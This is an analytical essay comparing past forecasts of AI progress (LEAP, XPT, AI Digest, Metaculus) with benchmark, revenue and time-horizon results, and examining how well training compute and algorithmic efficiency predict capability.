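### LEAP forecasts and what has happened since

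LEAP began three years later, after forecasters had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table combines his figures with Epoch AI's revenue data and the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's reports.

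| Measure | Median forecasts | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | End of 2030: experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 2026: experts 14% | 33% or 53%, depending on the source |
| METR's 80% time horizon | End of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026: superforecasters $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |
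| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030: experts 18%, public 10% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |

The largest miss was on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues found that only 23% of experts had a central forecast of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. According to Todd's figures, AI systems passed that level more than four years before then. Todd forecast scores of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025.

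Part of the rise from 40% to 94% may come from more accurate marking. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026, addressing errors in 42% of its problems. The 40% score came before the correction and the 94% score probably came after it. If the original answer key was wrong for some problems, a model that solved them correctly would have been marked wrong on the old version and right on the new one.

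The correction also affects how the LEAP question will resolve, since its rules call for a run on the April 2025 version if the problems change. If every flawed problem had a wrong answer on file, a perfect mathematician would score only 58% on that version, well below the experts' 75%. Many of the errors may have been less serious, so the ceiling is probably higher, but the official result may not be 94%.

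LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a LEAP survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a score on its "Hard" level of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if later sets of problems prove harder, so the forecast for 2026 was already too low around the start of that year.

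Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, compared with the institute's 33%. The two figures probably refer to different sets or subsets, because the benchmark's problems change over time and its organisers group them by difficulty. Both figures are also imprecise. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the Hard subset had only 15 problems. When the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, and 53% would be eight. The experts' median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, which is three too few on the institute's figure. If the 15 problems were a sample from a much larger collection of similar ones, a score of 33% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so although the forecast was too low, the benchmark is too small to show precisely by how much.

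Todd says that most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to be three hours by the end of 2026, and that a model had already reached this in April. Todd's own forecast was six hours. The comparison is closer with the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, which were 3 hours for the public, 3 hours 24 minutes for experts and 3 hours 30 minutes for superforecasters. LEAP ran the survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and told panellists that the longest horizon so far was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was above only the public's median. The institute notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

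**Revenue.** The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' $90 billion forecast even sooner. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) reports that their combined revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first part of 2026. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, and he thinks this may be his one overoptimistic forecast. The AI 2027 scenario put the largest company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

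Todd also lists AI use at work as an underestimate, since most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025 and the figure was 5.7%. But the survey had told forecasters that the share in November 2024 was 2%, so those who predicted 4% expected usage to double. The researchers behind the 2% figure later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint of 4.1%, which implies that usage grew by about 40%. The forecasts were probably too low because the starting figure was too low, and forecasters may even have expected faster growth than occurred. Since 5.7% is within the revised range for 2024, it is hard to tell how much usage grew, if at all.

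Forecasts about original mathematics may turn out to be the furthest off, though this depends on a proof that mathematicians have not fully checked. People have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but that validating the result could take years.

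### Forecasts for 2025 that were close or too high

Readers of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, they forecast five benchmark scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of the 421 respondents with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
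| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the level human experts reached. Of the four percentage scores, two were higher than the median forecast, one was lower and one was nearly equal. The Cybench forecast was the only large underestimate. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in computer security because these would attract scrutiny, so part of the error was in predicting what companies would disclose.

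These respondents were unusual. The AI Digest recruited them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their enthusiasm may have offset the usual tendency to underestimate progress. But those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later.

Even this group underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It expected $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and they reached $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

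A small group of Metaculus forecasters was at one stage far too optimistic about FrontierMath. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) recorded a median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters. The middle half of the forecast ran from 52% to 78.5%, and the actual score was well below that range. By the time 22 people had forecast, the estimate was 42.4%.

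### How percentages mislead

Todd traces some of his errors to the way he read benchmark scores. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. To see why, divide the share of problems a model solves by the share it fails. This gives its odds of success, and the natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

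On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, log-odds rise steadily with capability, but the percentage score rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.71 (from −3.89 to −3.18). Going from 10% to 20% raises them by 0.81, and going from 10% to 12% raises them by only 0.20.

Suppose a model starts at 2% and its odds of success double every six months. Its score rises to about 4% after six months, then to 7.5%, 14%, 25%, 39.5% and 57% at six-month intervals. At the end of the first year, a forecaster sees that the score gained 3.6 points in the last six months. If she expects the same gain every six months, she predicts 22% two years later. The score by then is 57%, even though the odds have kept doubling at the same rate.

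This mistake accounts for only part of the largest errors. In Steinhardt's contest, the forecast for MATH implied that the odds of success would double in the first year, but they rose nearly 14-fold. For FrontierMath, extending the log-odds trend from 19% in April 2025 and 40% at the end of that year would have given about 65% for September 2026. That is closer to the reported 94% than the experts' forecasts were, but still far too low. Either progress sped up or the corrected problems raised the score, and probably both happened.

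### Expecting a return to slower growth

Capability scores began rising faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd says his forecasts were often about halfway between the faster recent trend and the slower one before it. The faster trend continued. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further.

His choice was reasonable at the time. In many fields fast growth is followed by a slower period, and the supercomputer forecasts of 2022 failed because they extended a trend that was about to slow. A forecaster who averages two possible growth rates will usually be wrong, but by less than someone who picks the wrong rate. When many forecasters hedge toward the slower rate and the faster one persists for years, their forecasts are consistently too low.

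The revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey were too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, but much more because revenue grew faster than many respondents assumed. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but actual revenue grew nearly fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

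### New methods

Benchmark scores can also jump when researchers find a better way to train or use a model, and extending a benchmark's past trend gives little warning of when this will happen. Minerva raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50% in one step. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

In July 2022 Steinhardt listed ways developers might raise the MATH score over the following year, estimated how much each might add, and assumed that only some would happen. The record rose by 18 points when OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 further on mathematical text and on its own correct step-by-step solutions. Steinhardt attributed about 6 points to the stronger base model and about 8 to the training on worked solutions. He had foreseen most of the sources of improvement, and nearly all of them happened. But he had forgotten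 that the next generation of models would be trained on more data as well as being larger, which he thought added another 2 points.

His forecast was accurate partly because the contest excluded one of the improvements. A better method of choosing among the model's answers would have added about 10 points, but its developers had trained it on data that the rules did not allow. That would have brought the result to near 80%, and his forecast would probably have been too low as well.

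A list of possible improvements will almost certainly be incomplete. Steinhardt learned to leave room for "other" sources of progress that he could not name. Doing so usually raises a forecast's median and lengthens its upper tail, since unforeseen methods can raise the best score on record but never lower it.

### Should forecasters move today's forecasts earlier?

If forecasters have kept underestimating AI, they may still be doing so, which would be a reason to move their predicted dates earlier. This argument depends on four premises.

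Premise 1: Past forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low.

The second premise is that the errors came from forecasters' lasting habits, such as reading scores on a linear scale or expecting growth to slow, rather than from a few one-off surprises.

Premise 3: The people making today's forecasts still have those habits and have not corrected for them.

Premise 4: The same habits affect the quantities that today's forecasts are about.

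Conclusion: Today's forecasts are probably too low or too late, and readers should adjust them.

There is good evidence that most past forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, although the AI Digest survey and the early Metaculus forecast for FrontierMath show that not all were. The other premises are more doubtful.

Researchers want benchmarks that current AI systems fail but future ones might pass. A benchmark that looks hopeless for decades attracts little interest, and one that models have nearly mastered makes a dull forecasting question. Scores on the benchmarks used in forecasting contests may therefore be unusually likely to rise quickly. If so, errors in forecasting them are weaker evidence about AI in general.

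But choosing benchmarks this way does not excuse the forecasts, because the forecasters knew which benchmarks they were forecasting and could have checked how quickly scores on other new benchmarks had risen. A reader of Steinhardt's first report gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. MATH was also not an obvious candidate for rapid progress. When Steinhardt's group released it, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far beyond what AI systems could do.

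The objection is stronger when the errors are used to adjust forecasts on other subjects. Open Philanthropy published Prieto's finding that forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in compute and the number of AI publications. Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated progress on misleading images. Raising all these forecasts would have improved some and made others worse.

How accurate forecasts appear also depends on which ones are scored. Todd scores five of his own LEAP forecasts; three fell within his stated range and two were much too low. LEAP has asked dozens of questions, and people are more likely to write about the ones with surprising answers.

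The misses are not independent, because better language models raise scores on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the mathematical olympiad together. If the four XPT outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 0.003% chance of all four occurring, which would be overwhelming evidence of bias. If a single development caused all four, that chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave to the least likely outcome. For the experts, the chance rises from about 0.2% to as much as 8.6%.

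The LEAP results also have a common cause. Reasoning models and the agents built on them improved mathematics, programming and the length of tasks that AI can complete, and their sales produced much of the revenue. The record since 2021 may contain only two large surprises, the rapid gains from bigger and better-trained language models in 2022 and 2023 and those from reasoning models afterward. Progress was faster than forecast both times, but if each surprise had an even chance of going either way, the two would match by luck half the time. Counting the benchmarks that forecasters underestimated is therefore not enough to show that they habitually underestimate AI. Their own accounts of how they reasoned, such as Todd's, provide some of the other evidence needed.

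Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd says they were right. He wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". So by his account, the people who underestimated benchmark scores did not also underestimate AI's economic effects. A benchmark score can rise as soon as a developer releases a better model, but a change in national output requires firms to reorganise work and invest in new systems.

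This success was easy, however, because GDP and employment change slowly. A forecast of no dramatic change over a year or two is nearly always right, whether or not the forecaster understands AI, so it is weak evidence that the same people would notice a large change coming. The success does show that a correction derived from benchmark scores cannot simply be applied to economic forecasts. Whether that correction applies to forecasts of when general AI will arrive depends on how the forecasters define general AI.

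Surveys show that forecasters have adjusted somewhat. In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP asked panellists how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. Superforecasters had been more sceptical than experts in the XPT, but their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Todd says he corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

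Other evidence suggests that the adjustment was too small. GPT-5.2 beat the experts' LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2026 soon after they made it, and Claude Mythos came close to their time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a prediction about the limits of AI at playing video games had already failed by June, after Anthropic's Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours.

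Even if some bias remains, the old errors are a poor guide to its size. On MATH in 2022, the actual odds of success were about seven times those implied by the Hypermind forecast. Applying the same sevenfold correction to the odds in the AI Digest survey's forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 would have raised the forecast to 82%, twice the score that AI systems reached.

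## How far training compute predicts what AI systems can do

A forecaster who doubts that a benchmark's past scores are a good guide to its future ones can start from training compute instead. The usual argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Training compute will keep growing at a rate that past data show.
2. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error by a regular amount.
3. Lower prediction error gives a model the abilities that people care about.

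If all three are true, extending the growth of compute is enough to forecast what AI systems will be able to do.

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but limits on chips and training time may slow that growth. Sarma and colleagues think compute trends are useful for prediction because they follow from hardware economics. They also want independent researchers to check the predictions of compute-based models against outcomes, a test the field still lacks.

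### What a scaling law predicts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.

A scaling law is an equation that relates loss to the resources used in training. Researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fit a curve to the results. The best-known law comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla:

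loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the other values from the data. E is the error that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger and the third as it trains on more text. If a developer increases both in the best proportion, the law depends only on training compute, C:

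loss = E + K / C^γ

If γ is 0.15, ten times as much compute lowers the avoidable part of the loss by about 29%, and a hundred times as much halves it. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase in compute.

This regularity is the best-supported part of the argument, but it depends on developers increasing the data along with the parameters. If they enlarge a model and train it on the same text, the third term, which depends on the data, does not change. The law also covers only pre-training, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of compute used for reinforcement learning.

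### From loss to test scores

A fall in loss does not show which problems a model has learned to solve. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right to solve it. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves 11% of such problems. At 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. Scoring each step separately would make the same improvement look much smoother.

Many researchers therefore compare compute with benchmark scores directly, without using the loss. David Owen found in 2024 that compute predicts scores moderately well, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute rises, so they are hardest to forecast while they are still near zero. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem by five. On a 100-problem benchmark, a model that solves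 one problem would then be forecast to solve 56 with a thousand times as much compute, but one more correct answer at the start would raise that forecast to 72.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) analyzed about 100 public models instead of training new ones. A few underlying abilities accounted for the models' performance, and model families differed only in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities. Some skills that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models improved smoothly with scale and could be predicted from smaller models. The paper also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests. These results are good evidence that scores on one kind of test can predict scores on another, but weaker evidence that compute can predict them, because model families varied widely in how much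 compute they needed.

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability figure per model, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For models that share a training method, they expect capability to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the training method. For three generations of Meta's Llama models, k was between 0.12 and 0.20. These values correspond to a gain of roughly 7 to 11 points for a tenfold increase in compute on the ECI's published scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

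The gain is sometimes less even. Meta trained the three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so their training compute rises in proportion to their parameters. From the 8-billion-parameter version to the 70-billion-parameter version, compute rises almost ninefold and the ECI score rises by 10 points. From 70 billion to 405 billion, compute rises nearly sixfold but the score rises by only 3.5 points. Under the scaling law, enlarging a model without adding data brings diminishing returns, which may explain the smaller gain. Part of the difference may also be due to chance, because the scores are uncertain by several points.

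A model's overall capability score doesn't show which tasks it is good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall score predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models beat their predicted scores and several Claude models fell short. Compute cannot show which skills a company will choose to concentrate on, and Ho and colleagues take these results as weak evidence that the companies choose different ones.

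Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of the abilities people care about. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported a trial of six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which have the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The third premise is therefore the weakest. Compute may predict average test scores fairly well and still poorly predict when a system can do a particular job.

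### Effective compute

A newer model usually performs better than an older one trained with the same compute, because developers have found better designs, data and training methods. Forecasters allow for this by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If developers need a third as much compute as a year ago to reach the same performance, efficiency has tripled.

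Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches 3,375 times its starting level after three years. If efficiency instead grows sixfold each year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and reaches 27,000 times its starting level over the same period. Two forecasters who agree about chips and budgets could therefore differ by a factor of eight in their three-year forecasts of effective compute.

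The claim that effective compute predicts capability can be impossible to test. Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from how well models perform for their compute. If a model does better than expected, they can conclude that efficiency improved, so no result would count against the claim. A fair test requires estimating efficiency before the model comes out.

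### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Several estimates put algorithmic progress at around 3 or 4 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three of them. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or a gain of 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 times from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI's figure is about training, Gundlach and colleagues' is about running finished models, and Amodei's is a guess.

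Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency grows by a factor of about 6 a year. This is e^(0.297/0.168), where 0.297 is the yearly rise in b among leading models and 0.168 is the average value of k.

The result depends heavily on k. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must have produced most of the progress. The value of k from the Llama 2 models gives a gain of 4 times a year, while the value from Llama 3.1 gives 20 times. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50 times. Ho and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1 differs and are more suspicious of its result, but they found no strong reason to exclude it.

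They also estimated k from every model with a compute figure, which lowered the gain to 2.7 times a year. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the benefit of the methods is counted as a benefit of compute. The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If some methods help large models more, small Llama models are a poor guide to frontier models.

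The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each level of performance, the post fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line shows a 16-fold gain in compute efficiency per year, and an average weighted by judgement gives about 60-fold. The author expected a gain of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

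These figures measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. A developer who is catching up can copy known methods and train a small model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), but the first developer to reach that level has no such help. Catch-up estimates can help forecast when smaller companies will match today's best systems, but multiplying them by the growth of the largest training runs would probably exaggerate progress at the frontier.

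Efficiency could also appear to rise faster than it really does if companies train newer models to do well on popular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on benchmarks that leading developers report with results on benchmarks they don't. Models did slightly better on the reported benchmarks, but chance could explain the difference.

Comparing single models over short periods can give absurd estimates of how fast training efficiency improves. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute, according to the estimates that Ho and colleagues used. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

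### Capability has grown faster than compute explains

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. A later analysis, with data to September 2026, grouped models by type and found that scores rose by 14 points a year for leading reasoning models since September 2024 and by 6 points a year for the leading models without reasoning that came before or alongside them. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, so its newer scores may not match these exactly.

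Capability growth accelerated at about the time reasoning models arrived, and these models are a much more likely cause than training compute. Training compute grew nearly fourfold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, slightly below its longer trend.

The acceleration in AI capabilities is fairly well supported, but not certain. Ho and colleagues found that the growth rate of their capability measure almost doubled in 2024, but when they tried the same method on simulated data with steady growth, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time. Epoch AI has since looked for a break in the trends of four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. It found one in the ECI and some of the others.

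The table compares Epoch AI's August 2026 estimates of training compute with ECI scores from the following month.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 130.0 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 146.9 |
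| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.2 |

For these models, release date predicts the score better than training compute does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 23 points higher than GPT-4 with less than half the compute. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, and Ho and colleagues found that across a much larger set, models with more compute tend to be more capable. But some of that relationship exists because compute grew during the same years that methods improved.

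If a tenfold increase in compute adds 7 to 11 points, fivefold annual growth in training compute adds about 5 to 8 points a year with unchanged methods. That is between a third and a little over half of the recent pace of 14 points a year. Matching that pace would require effective compute to grow about 20-fold a year if a tenfold increase adds 11 points, or 100-fold if it adds 7. Since training compute grows fivefold, efficiency would have to improve by a factor of 4 to 20 a year. This matches the range from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models but does not independently confirm it, because both estimates assume the same 7 to 11 points and use much of the same benchmark data.

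Missing compute estimates make it harder to compare compute with capability in 2026. The best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, while Grok 4 remained the largest known training run. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing their compute, found better methods, or both. Capability kept rising at about the same rate, but outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from more compute.

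### GPT-5 as a hard case

GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI, although it probably used only about a sixth of the training compute. If the two models had differed only in compute, GPT-5 should have scored 5 to 8 points lower. Other differences must therefore have added about 18 to 21 points, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Even if the estimates are wrong and OpenAI used the same compute for both models, compute explains none of the 12-point gap.

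GPT-5 had more effective compute almost by definition, as a defender of the compute argument could point out. But this would not have helped a forecaster who did not know beforehand how much compute the new training methods would save.

A better reply is that training compute was the wrong measure. It leaves out the compute used in the experiments behind GPT-5's methods and the compute GPT-5 uses to reason before it answers. A forecast based on OpenAI's total research compute, which was still rising, could have predicted a better model that year.

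GPT-5 shows that when methods change quickly, training compute can fail to predict capability for at least one generation of models, and forecasters often want to know about only one or two generations. It does not show that large training runs have stopped being useful, since OpenAI might have made a better model than GPT-5 by applying the same methods to one as large as GPT-4.5.

### The shortage of joint measurements

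Testing directly how well compute predicts capability requires models with both a compute estimate and a good measure of capability. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, searched the public record up to 12 August 2026 for such models. The audit covers 62 selected systems, 27 of them closed and 35 with publicly downloadable parameters.

Only seven of the 62 models have both a compute estimate and a 50% time horizon from METR. All 35 open models have compute estimates, but none has a METR horizon in Costa's record. Among the closed models, 26 have a horizon, but 19 of those lack a compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026. Adding more models of the same kinds would not help much, because few would have both figures.

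One could draw a line through the seven systems, but it would not show whether their horizons lengthened because of compute, better methods or more inference. Developers' disclosure of compute also depends on the company, the period and whether the model is open, so the models with known compute may differ systematically from the rest.

Costa also compared version 1.0 of METR's time-horizon measure with its replacement, version 1.1. Across seven systems measured on both versions, counted separately from the seven above, the logarithm of the new horizon rises by 1.206 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the old one (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same amount and leaves growth rates unchanged. Instead, a doubling on the old scale becomes a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and a doubling time of seven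 months becomes 5.8 months. A forecaster who joined old and new measurements without adjusting for this could mistake the change of version for faster progress.

The evidence for that slope is weak. The bottom of the interval is barely above 1, and the estimate ranges from 1.126 to 1.275 when one system is dropped at a time. With seven systems, there is a good chance of detecting a slope only if it differs from 1 by at least about 25%. Reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems. Costa's calculation also treats the old horizons as exact, although they too have measurement errors.

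Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and more demanding reasoning. The slope relating the two sets of scores is 0.976, close to 1, when scores are in log-odds, but 1.312 when they are in percentages. Part of an apparent change in the rate of progress may therefore come from the choice of scale.

The record also depends heavily on one organisation. METR's horizon measurements make up 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's audit. METR used much the same tasks and procedures for all 52, so an error in its method could affect every one.

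Costa's paper is a single-author preprint. Costa chose the 62 systems rather than sampling them at random, so the percentages describe only those systems. The basic problem is still easy to confirm, because Epoch AI's own table has the same gap for 2026.

### What slower growth in compute would do

Few leading AI models have both measurements, so another way to study compute is to model how it affects progress and check the model's assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does this to estimate how time horizons would change if companies expanded their compute more slowly.

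They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. Training compute raises effective compute directly. Compute spent on experiments raises it indirectly, because researchers use experiments to find better methods, though these get harder to find over time. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate,

growth of time horizon = c × growth of total research compute

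where c is a constant and both rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. For example, if horizons had been doubling every seven months, they would then double every 14. A milestone eight doublings away would arrive in a little over nine years instead of less than five.

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, which imply that compute will grow at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. In their forecast, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the earlier trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because the horizon starts out shorter and more of its growth happens after the slowdown.

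Researchers tested the assumption that time horizons rise steadily with compute on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Each family has several sizes trained by nearly the same method. For Llama, they measured some horizons directly, though less carefully than in METR's usual evaluations, and estimated the rest from benchmark scores. Once they allowed for different starting levels, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

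The horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suspected that this was because developers had enlarged the models without adding data in proportion. They used the Chinchilla law to calculate each model's expected loss, then found the least compute that could have produced that loss with the best balance of parameters and data. With these adjusted figures, the single slope explained 95% of the variation. This supports the idea that compute improves performance consistently when methods stay the same, but the evidence comes from only two model families, neither at the frontier.

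The model depends more heavily on its assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out AI systems speeding up AI research without more hardware. An extended version also includes research labour as an input. If labour keeps growing quickly while compute growth slows, the delays would be shorter than in the main forecast.

The model also assumes that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which counts against this assumption unless research compute accelerated at the same time. If reasoning models caused the change, a new method altered the relationship that the forecast assumes is fixed, and another new method could alter it again.

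The predicted delays would begin only when compute growth slows, so they can't be tested yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though that spending includes the cost of serving customers.

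## Expert and crowd judgement compared with extending a trend

LEAP pays each of its experts $2,000 a year, while extending a trend line costs nothing. Forecasters are worth that money only if they are more accurate than the trend line or can tell when the trend is about to change.

### The XPT forecasters and two simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute scored XPT participants against two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues", on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Individual participants did not beat either rule. Their median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat "no change" but no evidence that it beat the trend.

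The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain.

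The institute thinks the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of ten unrelated disasters a 3% chance. There is a 74% chance that none of them happens, in which case a rule that gives every disaster a 0% chance gets a perfect score. Over thousands of such questions, the forecasters would score slightly better, with an average Brier score of 0.0291 compared with 0.03 for the rule. A tournament of a few dozen questions cannot detect a difference that small.

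Other questions were about quantities that change slowly. Extending the trend can't produce a large error on these, so a forecaster who departs from it can gain little accuracy and can easily add error.

AI benchmark scores change quickly, so the overall result may not hold for them. The institute's summary combines all subjects and has no separate scores for the two rules on AI. In the other possible comparisons, extending a trend would have beaten the forecasters on training compute and FrontierMath but not on the fastest supercomputer.

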